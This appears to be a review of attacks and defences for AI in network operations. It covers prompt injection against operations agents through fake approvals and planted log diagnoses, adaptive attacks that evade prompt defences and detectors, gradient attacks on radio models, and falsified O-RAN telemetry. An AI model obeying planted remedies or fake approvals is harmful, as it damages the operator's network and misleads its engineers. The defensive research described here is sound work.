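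Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Of the 44 unsafe actions that remained with data marking, 39 came from Qwen and only one from Llama. The marked prompt would fail nearly half the time on Qwen, but an engineer who tested it only on Llama would think the problem almost solved. A prompt defence therefore needs retesting whenever the operator changes the model.

Strong attacks succeeded about three times as often as weak ones against every defence that relied on a model. The safety instructions may explain part of this, because they tell the model that an approved change is allowed, and a fake approval appears to meet that condition. According to the paper, the model sees the task, the text and the tools, but not the separate fields that store the approval records, so it has to judge from the text whether an approval is real.

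Much of the fall in unsafe actions with the second model call, from 82.50% to 10.00% of attack cases, was probably due to safety instructions in the first call. The second call, which acts as a judge, blocked 36 cases (15%), and 24 unsafe actions still went through, so at most 60 unsafe proposals can have reached it. That is far fewer than the 198 that the undefended agents made and about as many as the agents made with safety instructions. The first call therefore probably included those instructions already, though the paper doesn't say so. If it did, the judge caught no more than 36 of 60 unsafe proposals.

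Blocking the configuration tool left 12 unsafe actions, all of them requests for the network's internal layout. Prompt defences prevented few of these, with 11 of the 12 cases still unsafe with safety instructions and 10 with data marking. The instructions focus on high-impact changes, so the models may not have treated requests for information as dangerous. The 12 cases come from only four scenarios run on three models, too few to measure this weakness accurately.

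### Why blocking the tool failed, and what the gate checks

The blocked tool rejected all 30 approved changes (10 scenarios on three models), so it is useless to an operator whose agent is supposed to make changes. Agents with no defence applied all 30, but they also applied most of the changes attackers requested. Agents with safety instructions also applied all 30 approved changes.

The researchers did not test reminders, data marking or the second model call on approved changes. The second call might do badly on these, because the judging model is required to treat configuration changes as needing approval but can't check whether approval was given. If it applies that rule strictly, it will reject genuine changes along with fake ones.

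The gate allows a configuration change only if the trusted records show all of the following:

- the change has approved status;
- its maintenance window is open;
- the approved tool, device and patch are the ones the model proposed;
- the record has a change request number.

If anything is missing or different, the code substitutes a safe action, starting with fetching logs. The gate allowed all 30 approved changes, and none of the 240 attacks ended in an unsafe action. In a useful software test that did not involve a language model, the gate's code also made the right decision on all 10 valid records and all 90 faulty ones, which had errors such as the wrong device or an expired window.

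The gate does not make the model harder to fool. It blocked 198 of the 240 proposals, the same as the number of unsafe actions in the undefended setting, so the models evidently still chose the attacker's action 82.50% of the time. The benchmark scores only the final action, so a case would still count as safe if the agent also wrote a report that repeated the attacker's false story. An engineer might then act on that report.

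The gate's usefulness score is also generous. In 238 of the 240 attacks, the system ended with an action that counted as useful, but fetching logs usually counts, and the gate does that first when it blocks something. The score shows that the gate doesn't leave the agent stuck, but it gives little evidence about whether the agent would have found the fault.

Without a defence, 77% of the models' outputs across all scenarios needed format repairs before scoring, often because the model had used a non-standard name for a device or an argument. The gate compares these names with the approval record, and the researchers applied it after the repairs. Without a good repair step, the gate would probably reject an operator's genuine changes because of errors such as a misspelt router name.

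### What 0 of 240 can establish

No failures in 240 cases does not prove a failure rate of zero. The researchers express the uncertainty with a Wilson interval, a standard way to find the range of true rates that fit an observed proportion. For x events in n cases, with p = x/n, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

When there are no events, p is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). Since z² is 3.84, the upper limit for 0 of 240 is 3.84/243.84, or 1.58%. When every case is a success, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 30 approved changes out of 30, the lower limit is 30/33.84, or about 89%.

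Both calculations assume independent cases, but the same 80 attacks and 10 approved changes recur across the three models. The gate's code does not take into account which model made a proposal, so repeating a scenario with another model adds little information about the gate. Counting each scenario once raises the upper limit for unsafe actions to 3.84/83.84, or 4.6%, and reduces the lower limit for approved changes to 10/13.84, or 72%.

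Even the wider interval describes the gate poorly, because the gate's success follows from its design. None of the attacks came with a matching approval record, so the code blocked the change whatever the model proposed. The gate will stop every unapproved change as long as the records are trustworthy, but an attacker who can write to them may succeed every time. The researchers say their result depends on the integrity of these records.

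The records could be genuine and still allow a harmful action. Suppose the operator has approved a patch for tonight and an engineer has already applied it. An attacker's note leads the agent to apply it again, which restarts the router. Every field matches, and the paper describes no check on whether the approved work has already been done. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), both at Google, propose such a check in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where the code around the model keeps approvals outside the prompt and records how many times each has been used.

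Shah and Kathrotia also explain why an agent's memory is a poor place to keep approvals. When software merges and shortens an agent's stored notes, it can keep a claim but drop the fact that it came from an untrusted source. For example, "A ticket comment says the manager approved this" can become "the manager approved this". They cite a study that found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

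An attacker could also avoid the gate by using the tools that it leaves open. For instance, injected text might lead the agent to open an incident ticket containing a false diagnosis, and a second agent might later read that ticket as a colleague's report. *NetInjectBench* stops after one tool call, so it can't measure this. Longer chains do occur elsewhere. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies and incidents involving language-model applications and concluded that many of the attacks passed through four or more stages. (Their abstract counts at least 21 and their introduction at least 15.)

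### How an outsider gets text into a log

Attackers can write text into tickets, and they can also get it into an operator's logs without having access to them. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. They used only the public interface of each application to attack agents that diagnose faults in IT systems (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations).

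The attack relies on how applications record errors. If a visitor asks to follow a user who doesn't exist, the application may log the failure along with the name the visitor typed, which can be a whole sentence. An outsider can therefore write text into the log by making faulty requests, without breaking into anything. Enough errors will also raise the alert that starts the agent.

The planted sentence gives a false cause for the errors and a harmful remedy. For example, the attacker might write that the current database version is causing the errors and that the fix is to return to an older version, which has a known security hole. This supplies the cause and remedy that the agent is supposed to find. The attack falls on the border between prompt injection and false data. The remedy is an instruction from the attacker, but the agent follows it because it seems to serve the operator's goal.

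Pasquini and colleagues tested three applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times on isolated test systems. Across the 180 trials, the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's remedy 90% of the time. A language model judged whether the agent's remedy matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 decisions they checked by hand. When the agent ran on a schedule and had no alert to investigate, the attack still worked in 11 of 15 trials.

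Attacks succeeded least often against the hotel service, at 82%. It recorded the attacker's text only as part of a web address, and the encoding garbled the sentence. The content and format of an application's logs therefore affect the risk before any defence is added.

The agents also often made the false diagnoses more convincing by adding true details the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer asked to approve the change would see a remedy that seemed to be based on a careful inspection of the system.

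Ten familiar injection phrases, including the demand to ignore all previous instructions, all failed against GPT-4o in the set-up where the researchers' own attack had worked best. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the runs. By contrast, the weak attacks in *NetInjectBench*, which make similarly blunt demands, succeeded against the small undefended models 67.50% of the time. Better models seem to have learned to reject obvious commands, but a plausible explanation of a fault can still mislead them.

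Detectors also missed most of the planted diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and DataSentinel, a detector from academic research, flagged 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean data.

### Removing outsiders' words before the agent reads them

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence replaces text from visitors with labels, without trying to recognise attacks. Before the agent goes into service, the operator sends a unique marker through every input that a visitor can reach, then searches the telemetry for the marker. A language model helps to write a template for each affected type of entry that identifies the part that came from the visitor. From then on, ordinary code replaces that part with a label such as "User#12" before the agent sees it. The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice that one user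 caused 50 errors.

Cleaning the telemetry stopped every attack in the tests, with little loss of usefulness. On 12 fault-finding tasks, each run three times, one agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the original telemetry and 17 of 36 with the cleaned version. That difference could easily be chance, but 36 runs are too few to rule out a modest loss.

The method should suit radio telemetry, which is mostly numbers and fixed messages, though nobody has reported trying it there. An operator could replace any text that a phone or a customer supplies, such as the crash reports that Gajjar and Shah worry about. The method would not help with false numbers. It also would not work for tickets, because the agent needs to read the customer's description of the fault. The operator has to let that untrusted text in and control what the agent can do afterwards.

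The main weakness is coverage. If the marker never reaches some obscure input, that input will have no template and the attacker's words will pass through unchanged. The operator has an advantage in finding such inputs because it knows its own software, while the attacker usually has to guess.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The attacks in *NetInjectBench* are fixed texts that nobody revised after seeing how data marking or reminders worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when attackers do revise their texts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences tested, some of which were against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks.

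The automated attacks work by trial and error. A program repeatedly tries a text against the defended model, scores the result, and asks a language model for variations on the texts that came closest to succeeding. The method needs computing time and some way to tell whether attempts are getting closer, but it doesn't need any new insight into language models.

Two of the 12 defences resemble settings in *NetInjectBench*. One is data marking, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, whereas the reminders in *NetInjectBench* repeat a warning. On the AgentDojo benchmark, which Shi and colleagues also used, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences in as few as 1% of cases, while adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 95%.

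One successful injected text presented the attacker's task as a step that policy required before the agent could do what the user wanted. This is close to a fake approval. Emphasising the user's request didn't help because the model was still trying to fulfil it. The 18.33% for data marking in *NetInjectBench* is therefore best read as the rate for attackers who don't know about the marking or don't try to work around it.

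Detectors did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested in more than 90% of cases, and the fourth in 71%. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attackers didn't know how MELON worked, and in 95% when they did. In *NetInjectBench*, the second model call goes to a judge that is never shown the attacker's text. However, the judge does read a proposal written by a model that the attacker has misled, and nobody has tested whether an attacker could exploit this.

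People were more effective than the programs. In a red-teaming competition (an organised attempt to break the defences), more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against data marking and 178 against the repeated request. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

These rates describe a well-equipped attacker. Against the detectors, the automated search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone planting text in an operator's logs would rarely see that score and might learn only whether a router restarted. But the human participants often had limited feedback and still succeeded. Real attacks would probably work less than 95% of the time, but an operator has no good reason to rely on a rate as low as 1%.

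Rewording an attack gives no advantage against a policy gate, because the gate doesn't read the text. Nasr and colleagues did not test a policy gate, and *NetInjectBench* did not test attacks designed to defeat one. An attacker who understood the gate would probably stop refining the text and try to alter the records, reuse a valid approval or misuse a tool the gate leaves open.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

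None of these experiments used a current frontier model. *NetInjectBench* used small models from 2023 and 2024, Pasquini and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Nasr and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier. There is some evidence that newer models are more resistant. GPT-4.1 followed the planted diagnoses in 84% of trials, compared with 96% for the older GPT-4o, and sometimes identified repair advice as out of place in a log entry. But 84% is still high, and an improvement between two models is weak evidence about models released more than a year later.

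Developers' own test results are a weak guide to how models will behave in network operations. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between user and system messages, but a planted diagnosis may create no visible conflict. None of these studies measured how often a current frontier model would act on a false approval in a network ticket.

A low rate per attempt may also offer less protection than it appears to. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

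1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attacker whose phone files a report every five minutes gets 288 attempts a day. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success that day is 94%, and if each has a 0.1% chance, it is 25%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that rejects a sentence once will often reject it again, but an attacker can vary the sentence. The operator can reduce the number of attempts by limiting how many reports the agent reads from one source.

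## Small adversarial changes to channel measurements

Attackers can add adversarial perturbations to channel measurements, which describe how a signal changes as it travels between a base station and a phone. All the evidence on these attacks comes from simulations, one of which used data recorded on a radio emulator.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a model uses three scaled measurements to choose between two antenna positions, A and B. It calculates

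D = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃

and chooses A if D is positive. With measurements of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, D is 0.5, so the model correctly chooses A. Now an attacker can change each measurement by at most 0.1. Lowering x₁ and x₃ and raising x₂ gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0, so D becomes −0.1 and the model chooses B. There are eight ways to move all three measurements up or down by 0.1, and this is the only one that changes the choice.

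The **fast gradient sign method** (FGSM) finds this direction for any model whose slopes the attacker can calculate:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ).

Here x is the list of inputs and J measures the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how steeply J rises or falls as each input increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every input with a nonzero slope moves by ε. In the example, ε is 0.1 and the error grows as D falls, so the signs are −, + and −.

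In a neural network, the best direction changes as the inputs move. **Projected gradient descent** (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient each time, and pulls back any input that has moved by more than ε. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) tests both methods on software that identifies types of radio signal and describes PGD as typically more effective.

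The damage can grow quickly with the number of inputs. If n inputs have equal weight, n coordinated changes have n times the effect of one, while n random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically have about √n times the effect. With 10,000 inputs, coordinated changes therefore have about 100 times the effect of random noise. A model that tolerates noise can still fail under attack, and an experiment needs to test random noise as well to show how much of the damage comes from using the gradient.

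### What the attacker has to know and do

In a white-box attack, the attacker calculates the gradient exactly using the model's weights and current inputs, which an operator would normally keep private. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by querying the model, as *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) notes, but a phone user sees little of what a controller receives or decides. The attacker can also train a substitute model for the same task and attack that, because changes that fool one model often fool another. *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (2026) includes such an attack on software that chooses a base station's beam from reported signal strengths.

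The attacker must also get the altered numbers into the controller. The attacker's phone can report false channel measurements. If the base station measures the channel instead, the phone can distort the reference signal it sends for that measurement. An attacker can also transmit while someone else's phone is measuring.

*Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this last attack. The base station sends known signals called pilots, which the phone uses to estimate the channel. A neural network on the phone compresses the estimate, and another at the base station reconstructs it. An attacker who transmits during the pilots corrupts the estimate before compression. The compressed bits then pass error checks because they arrive intact, even though they describe the wrong channel.

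In one test, the attacker transmitted about 40% as much energy as the pilots. The error in the reconstructed channel had 121% of the channel's own energy (converted from decibels), compared with 9% when the interference was random. The reconstruction was therefore worse than an estimate of zero everywhere, which would have an error of 100%. The attacker did not need to observe the current channel, but did need its statistics, full knowledge of the neural networks and the pilots, and precise timing. Interference that strong is not a small change, and an operator might notice it.

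### The attack on Port-LLM

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Port-LLM*, adapted the language model GPT-2 to predict channel measurements. Their simulated phone has a fluid antenna, which can switch between 5,000 positions, called ports, in an area of about 8 by 15 centimetres. The user travels at 90 to 150 km/h. The channel at each port changes as the user moves, but another port may now have nearly the same channel that the current port had before, so switching to it keeps the connection steady.

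Port-LLM uses measurements of the channel at every port over the last eight moments to predict the channel at each port for the next eight. Ordinary code then selects the port whose predicted channel is closest to a reference. The researchers used the first six layers of GPT-2 and left most of their weights unchanged. They trained small additions to those layers, along with new layers that convert the measurements into the form GPT-2 uses internally.

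The reported accuracy of about 94.5% measures how close the predicted channel values are to the true ones, not how often the system selects the best port.

Bui, Trinh and Kim (2025), in *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G*, used gradients to alter the channel samples that Port-LLM reads. Their attacker observed the model's error and kept adjusting the changes to try to push accuracy below a set threshold. Accuracy settled at around 95% without an attack. Under attack, it began to fall once training had converged, and it fell clearly and consistently from the second attack phase onwards.

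The size of the decline is uncertain because Bui and colleagues plot it as a curve and give no value in the text. They also don't report the size of the changes, the gradient method they used, or any test with random noise. A fall to 90% would be alarming if the attacker had changed each measurement by 0.1%, but much less so if the changes were 20%. Port-LLM takes in 80,000 numbers at a time (two for each channel value), so tiny coordinated changes could plausibly do a lot of damage, but the published results don't show that they do.

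It is also unclear how much the lost accuracy would affect a user, since the wrong port may be almost as good as the right one. Zhang and colleagues used a more useful measure, the difference between the channel at the selected port and the reference. In their tests without an attacker, this difference had about 0.3% of the channel's energy. Bui and colleagues do not report this measure under attack.

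Their attacker also edited the samples directly, whereas a real attacker would have to produce the right changes across thousands of ports by radio. The model's error also depends on the true future channel, which a real attacker would not know in time.

### Why instructions about untrusted text do not help

The safety instructions that protected some models in *NetInjectBench* would not help Port-LLM, because it takes measurements as numbers and has no text prompt where the instructions could go.

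Some wireless models take a text prompt. *Large Language Models for Wireless Communications* (2025) describes a beam predictor that takes one as input alongside past beams and angles. A trained component converts the beams and angles into the model's internal format. An engineer could add a warning about altered measurements to the prompt, but the model would still need a way to distinguish them from true ones. The altered values contain no command for the model to ignore, and each may look like an ordinary measurement.

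### The proposed defence, and adversarial training

Bui and colleagues propose adaptive evolutionary defence (AED), which keeps searching for better protection as attacks change. One component generates defences and attacks using a language model for telecoms. A second uses small substitute models to estimate how well each defence would work, then tests only the best candidates on a digital twin. A coordinator deploys the strongest defence and monitors accuracy. If accuracy falls below a minimum, the system adjusts its defences until accuracy recovers. When AED detects an attack, it also freezes non-essential updates and limits access.

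With AED, Port-LLM took longer to train but then performed stably. Bui and colleagues again show this only as a curve and give no figure for how much accuracy AED recovered. They also don't identify the defence that AED eventually selected or state the minimum accuracy. These omissions make the result hard to reproduce and leave open whether a much simpler defence would have done as well.

In a live version, the coordinator would have to measure accuracy by comparing predictions with later measurements, which the attacker might also have altered. Bui and colleagues define a system as secure if its performance stays above the minimum under any attack, but AED can only test the attacks it generates.

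The obvious simpler defence is **adversarial training**, in which engineers train a model on altered inputs paired with the correct answers. They look for weights θ that minimise the average of

max J(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ within the limit ε,

where y is the correct answer. In each round, an attack such as PGD searches for the most harmful δ, and the model then learns from that example.

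Zhai and colleagues used this approach to protect their compression networks, alternating between training the attack and training the networks. They then optimised the attack again for the finished networks, which is a stricter test than reusing the attacks from training. Across six conditions, adversarial training cut the energy of the error by 42% to 58%, a substantial but incomplete recovery. If the error started at 121% of the channel's energy, even the largest cut would leave it at 51%, far above the 9% that random interference caused.

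The training also has to match what an attacker can do. *Where to Defend?* (2026) trains a transformer-based communication system against changes at three points inside the model. Those changes are not made over the air, so the test doesn't show whether the system would withstand a hostile transmitter.

### Attacks on allocators without a language model

Researchers had already used gradients to attack reinforcement learning agents that allocate radio resources. In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024), Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues attacked an xApp that served 40 users through four base stations in simulation. Its agent had trained on data from Colosseum, a large radio emulator. The attacker knew the agent's full policy and changed the agent's channel observations by at most 0.01.

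FGSM lowered the data rate of the video slice from 3.39 to 3.01 Mbps. An attack that took repeated steps lowered it to 2.36 Mbps, 30% below the original rate. Ergu and colleagues report no test with random noise, so it is unknown how much of the decline came from using the gradient. They suggest that fake phones or jammers could produce the false observations, but describe no test in which a transmitter did so.

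The paper's headline figures are larger but less reliable. The 40% fall in data rate comes from the low-latency slice, where the rate dropped from 0.05 to 0.03 Mbps. Because the paper rounds these rates to one significant digit, the true fall could be from 22% to 55%. The abstract also reports a 77.74% fall in packet delivery, but this is 100 minus the 22.26% delivered under attack. Without an attack, only 82.58% of packets arrived, so delivery fell by 60 percentage points, or 73%. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* lists RADAR, a later defence by the same lead author.

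*FGGM* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows less. The target is a simulated base station with several antennas and an agent that selects up to four users to serve at once. A group of malicious users has a copy of the agent but doesn't know the other users' current measurements. The copy contains the average and spread of the measurements from training, so the attackers assume that each victim's values lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the average.

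The attack method, FGGM, borrows a technique for verifying neural networks that calculates limits on the output for a given range of inputs. The attackers use gradients to choose false values for their own channels, aiming to lower the highest value the agent could assign to any group containing a victim. They calculate the false channel values once and reuse them throughout the attack.

With eight users, half of them attackers, the worst-off victim's data rate fell by 70%, from 88.5 to 26.6 MB/s. A version of PGD that sampled possible victim measurements, instead of calculating limits for the whole range, reduced the rate to about 52.3 MB/s. With 16 users, again half of them attackers, FGGM reduced the rate by 46%.

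Some of this damage did not require gradients. When the attackers reported random channel values, the agent performed no better than a scheduler that picks users at random. A single attacker using FGGM did much less harm, lowering the victims' rate by 9.5% more than random values did.

FGGM computes its changes, but they are not necessarily small. Le and colleagues let the attackers choose any values within two standard deviations of the average, so a report can look normal and still be far from the attacker's true channel. The attack therefore falls between an adversarial perturbation and a plain false report.

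### Why BRIDGE barely changed

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Hopping Low Earth Orbit Satellite Resource Allocation for Differentiated Services*, found much less damage. Their reinforcement learning agent, BRIDGE, points a simulated satellite's eight beams at areas containing 60 users and divides power among the beams. The researchers used FGSM, a repeated version of it, and PGD to change the satellite's record of each user's link gain, the strength of the channel between the satellite and that user. At a strength of 0.1, which allows changes of up to 10%, the attacks barely changed BRIDGE's reward.

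| Target | What the attacker changed | Limit | Attacker's knowledge | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port-LLM | Channel samples | Not reported | Model's gradients and error | Accuracy fell from about 95%; no value given |
| O-RAN allocator | Observed channel data | 0.01 | Full policy | Video data rate fell by 30% |
| Multi-antenna scheduler | Attackers' own channel values | 2 standard deviations from average | Policy and likely range of victims' values | Worst-off victim's rate fell by 46–70% |
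| BRIDGE | Link gains only | 10% of each value | Policy and current state | Reward barely changed |

The limits in the table use different scales, so 0.01 is not necessarily a weaker attack than 10%. The attack on the O-RAN allocator adds or subtracts a fixed amount, while the attack on BRIDGE changes each value in proportion to its size. If a scaled input is 0.02, the first attack can change it by 0.01 and the second by only 0.002.

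The attack on BRIDGE changed only 60 of the agent's 1,200 inputs, one link gain per user. The rest, such as the amount of data waiting for each user, stayed accurate. By contrast, the FGGM attackers falsified the channel values of half the users.

Zheng and colleagues also attribute the small effect to how BRIDGE selects areas. It ranks the areas its beams could serve and selects the highest-ranked ones, so a small change affects the selection only if it alters which areas rank highest.

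The attacks' objective probably mattered too. They were designed to make BRIDGE's original decision less likely. This doesn't necessarily reduce its reward, since another set of beams may serve users almost as well. Zheng and colleagues found that stronger attacks had a larger effect on this objective. FGGM instead targeted the agent's estimate of the value of serving the victims.

An attack can also harm individual users without changing the reward. In the 16-user FGGM test, the attack had no effect on the distribution of proportional fairness, the scheduler's reward, even though the worst-off victim lost 46% of its data rate. Zheng and colleagues checked individual users under PGD and found virtually no change. But total demand in that check was low enough for the satellite to serve most users almost fully, so there was little competition for an attacker to exploit.

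A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) attributes one case of apparent robustness to gradient masking, in which harmful changes exist but the gradient is a poor guide to finding them. There is no direct evidence of gradient masking in BRIDGE. Attacks that targeted the reward itself, changed more of the inputs or were generated using a substitute model would be a stronger test of its robustness. Zheng and colleagues limit their conclusion to bounded changes in link gain.

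### No direct comparison with a language model

Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that applied the same perturbation to a language model and a conventional reinforcement learning policy. The results above don't allow that comparison either, because Port-LLM predicts channels while the other three systems allocate resources. A fall in prediction accuracy is not comparable to a fall in data rate, even when both are reported as percentages.

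*A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) warns that a perturbation may affect more applications when one large model handles several tasks. This is a reasonable concern about how far an error could spread, but it doesn't show that such a model is easier to fool.

A partial comparison would be fairly easy to run. Zhang and colleagues already replaced GPT-2 in Port-LLM with four other kinds of neural network and compared their predictions without an attacker. Attacking all five versions under the same limit, using each version's own gradients, would show whether GPT-2 makes the predictor more fragile.

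Researchers cannot say whether a language model or a reinforcement learning agent is the more robust allocator without having both control the same simulated cell using the same measurements. They would also need to test both with random noise of the same size.

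## Falsified and malformed records in the controller's shared data

Attackers who can edit the controller's stored records don't need to calculate a perturbation or transmit anything. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious xApp that can read from and write to the shared data layer. They cite a study by the O-RAN Alliance's security group, which noted that such databases lacked robust authentication and authorisation. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) points out that an xApp can legitimately have write access to part of the store, and that loose access rules may let it add false telemetry that other applications read.

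The experiments on this problem used recorded messages and an emulated network, and they tested detectors, not controllers that allocate PRBs.

### Message names with the wrong letters

Dayaratne and colleagues' detectors look for an attack that silently disconnects a phone. Each phone has a temporary identifier, and an attacker who learns it can send a connection request in the victim's name. Messages sent this early in a connection have no integrity protection, so the base station accepts the request and deletes the victim's connection. A detector has to detect when a new request contains an identifier already in use.

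The malicious xApp tries to hide such requests by replacing some letters in the stored message names with look-alikes from other alphabets. The altered names look the same to a person but no longer match the characters a program is written to recognize. They contain no instructions, so this is malformed data rather than prompt injection.

The dataset had 1,016 messages from four phone models and the Colosseum emulator. It contained 20 attacks, 17 of which the researchers had added. They then altered five messages, including two attacks.

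The conventional detector was an **autoencoder**, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data and raises an alarm when it reconstructs something badly. Dayaratne and colleagues trained ten versions, which examined one to ten messages at a time. All ten crashed at the first altered message because their code could not convert the unfamiliar characters into numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, used without fine-tuning, processed every message in an average of 0.03 to 0.07 seconds.

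But it detected the attacks poorly. The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the fraction of alarms that are real) with recall (the fraction of attacks caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Llama's F1 was between 0.087 and 0.319, depending on how many messages it examined at once. Before the alterations, the autoencoders had scored above 0.75 in most cases. Only five messages were altered, so the alterations can't explain most of Llama's errors.

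Even the score of 0.319 may be no better than that of a detector that always raises an alarm. When a detector examines ten messages together, a single attack makes the whole group count as an attack. In a later version of the dataset, roughly a fifth of the groups contained an attack, so always raising an alarm would score about 0.3.

Dayaratne and colleagues acknowledge that the crash was a fault in the autoencoder's input handling and would be easy to prevent, but warn that the program might then skip the altered messages. It could instead treat them as suspicious. The protocol defines a fixed set of message names, so a few lines of code could raise an alarm at any other name. This check, which the researchers did not test, would have caught all five alterations, but it would miss an attacker who replaced one valid name with another.

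### From 0.319 to a perfect score

The same group reported much better results two months later in *From Description to Detection*. Llama now examined one message at a time, along with the previous message that had the same identifier. It caught all 20 attacks without a false alarm. In a separate test, it classified all five altered messages correctly, while the autoencoder crashed again.

| Detector and test | Kept running on altered messages? | F1 |
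|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, Dayaratne and colleagues | No | Above 0.75 in most cases before the alterations |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dayaratne and colleagues | Yes | 0.087–0.319 |
| Autoencoder, *From Description to Detection* | No | 0.80 before the alterations |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *From Description to Detection* | Yes | 1.00 |

The perfect score depended on small details of the prompt. Llama caught every attack when the program put the fields into a short phrase, but missed them all when the program pasted in the same fields raw, separated by commas. When the prompt left out the previous message, Llama again missed every attack, yet its accuracy was 98% because 996 of the 1,016 messages were normal. When it examined ten messages at once, its F1 fell to 0.225, lower than it would have scored by raising an alarm every time.

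The prompt also includes a description of the attack. The researchers had language models write 150 alternatives to their own description, and only two gave a perfect score. They conclude that a description's content matters more than its wording, and incomplete descriptions did score much lower. But even the 37 most complete descriptions averaged an F1 of only 0.435, so something besides the listed content must matter.

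The evidence on altered messages is limited because only two of them were attacks. Both were caught, but that result is consistent with a miss rate as high as 66%, by the Wilson interval used for *NetInjectBench*. According to the paper's appendix, altered characters could still get past a language model.

Explanations would help an operator judge an alarm, but asking Llama for them raised the average time to process an attack message from 0.05 to 0.7 seconds, which is most of the near-real-time RIC's one-second limit.

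### Inflated performance reports

A false number in the correct format won't crash anything. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) looks for such numbers in the performance reports that base stations send to the near-real-time RIC. It assumes an attacker who either intercepts the reports in transit or controls a base station. The paper calls this "poisoning", but the survey *From Telemetry to Intelligence* uses "poisoning" for changes to training data and "evasion" for changes to the data a trained model reads.

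Alimohammadi and colleagues connected a real controller platform, FlexRIC, to a commercial emulator that simulated three base stations and 50 phones. Every second, each phone's record listed its data rate, PRBs used and packets sent, separately for uplink and downlink. The attack multiplied the average and spread of some phones' figures by 1.2 to 1.5 for random periods.

The detector is a **long short-term memory** (LSTM) network, which processes records in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. It examines ten records at a time. It detected between 97.99% and 99.40% of the falsified records, wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of the genuine ones, and took 0.15 milliseconds per record. Three other kinds of neural network also detected more than 97.9% of the falsified records.

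With 50 phones, the system checks 180,000 records an hour, so these rates mean about 18 to 36 false alarms an hour. That is tolerable if each alarm discards only one record, but would be less so under another policy the researchers describe, which blocks the whole base station when the deviation is large.

These detection rates apply to one type of attack. The researchers also injected anomalies into the run that supplied the training data, so the detector was probably trained on similar attacks. The emulator didn't simulate fading or interference, which change genuine reports in a real network and could cause more false alarms. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) cites detection rates of 62% to 99% from earlier work on an LSTM detector, depending on how much the attacker inflated the values.

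Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their detector might miss slow falsification, which they did not test. An attacker who raised a figure by 0.1% every second would inflate it by 20% in about three minutes, yet the increase within any ten records would be less than 1%.

### Why some applications skip the check

The detector is an xApp that collects the reports, discards those that seem false and stores the rest in a shared database for other xApps to read. Its delay grows with the number of phones because it processes every record, averaging 7.1 milliseconds with 50 phones and 74 milliseconds with 500. The complete defence, which also searches incoming messages for known attack patterns, added less than 8 and 80 milliseconds in the same two cases.

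Most xApps can wait 74 milliseconds for the check because their reports arrive only once a second. But the fastest near-real-time loops last 10 milliseconds, so more than seven would pass before the check finished. The design therefore lets very time-sensitive xApps read the raw reports if the operator's policy permits it. Those xApps get their data sooner, but this detector doesn't protect them.

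A language model that needs hundreds of milliseconds to reply could usually tolerate the extra delay. A false report might still affect the model indirectly if a fast xApp acted on it. The telemetry would then accurately describe a network that the attacker had disrupted, so there would be no reason for the detector to reject it.

The detector also checks the reports before storing them, so it wouldn't detect changes that Dayaratne and colleagues' malicious xApp made afterwards. Alimohammadi and colleagues have a separate defence against tampered xApps, which periodically compares each xApp's code in memory with a trusted copy. It caught every injection of new code in their tests, but an xApp that was malicious when the operator installed it would match its trusted copy and pass the check.

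### Comparing signals with one another

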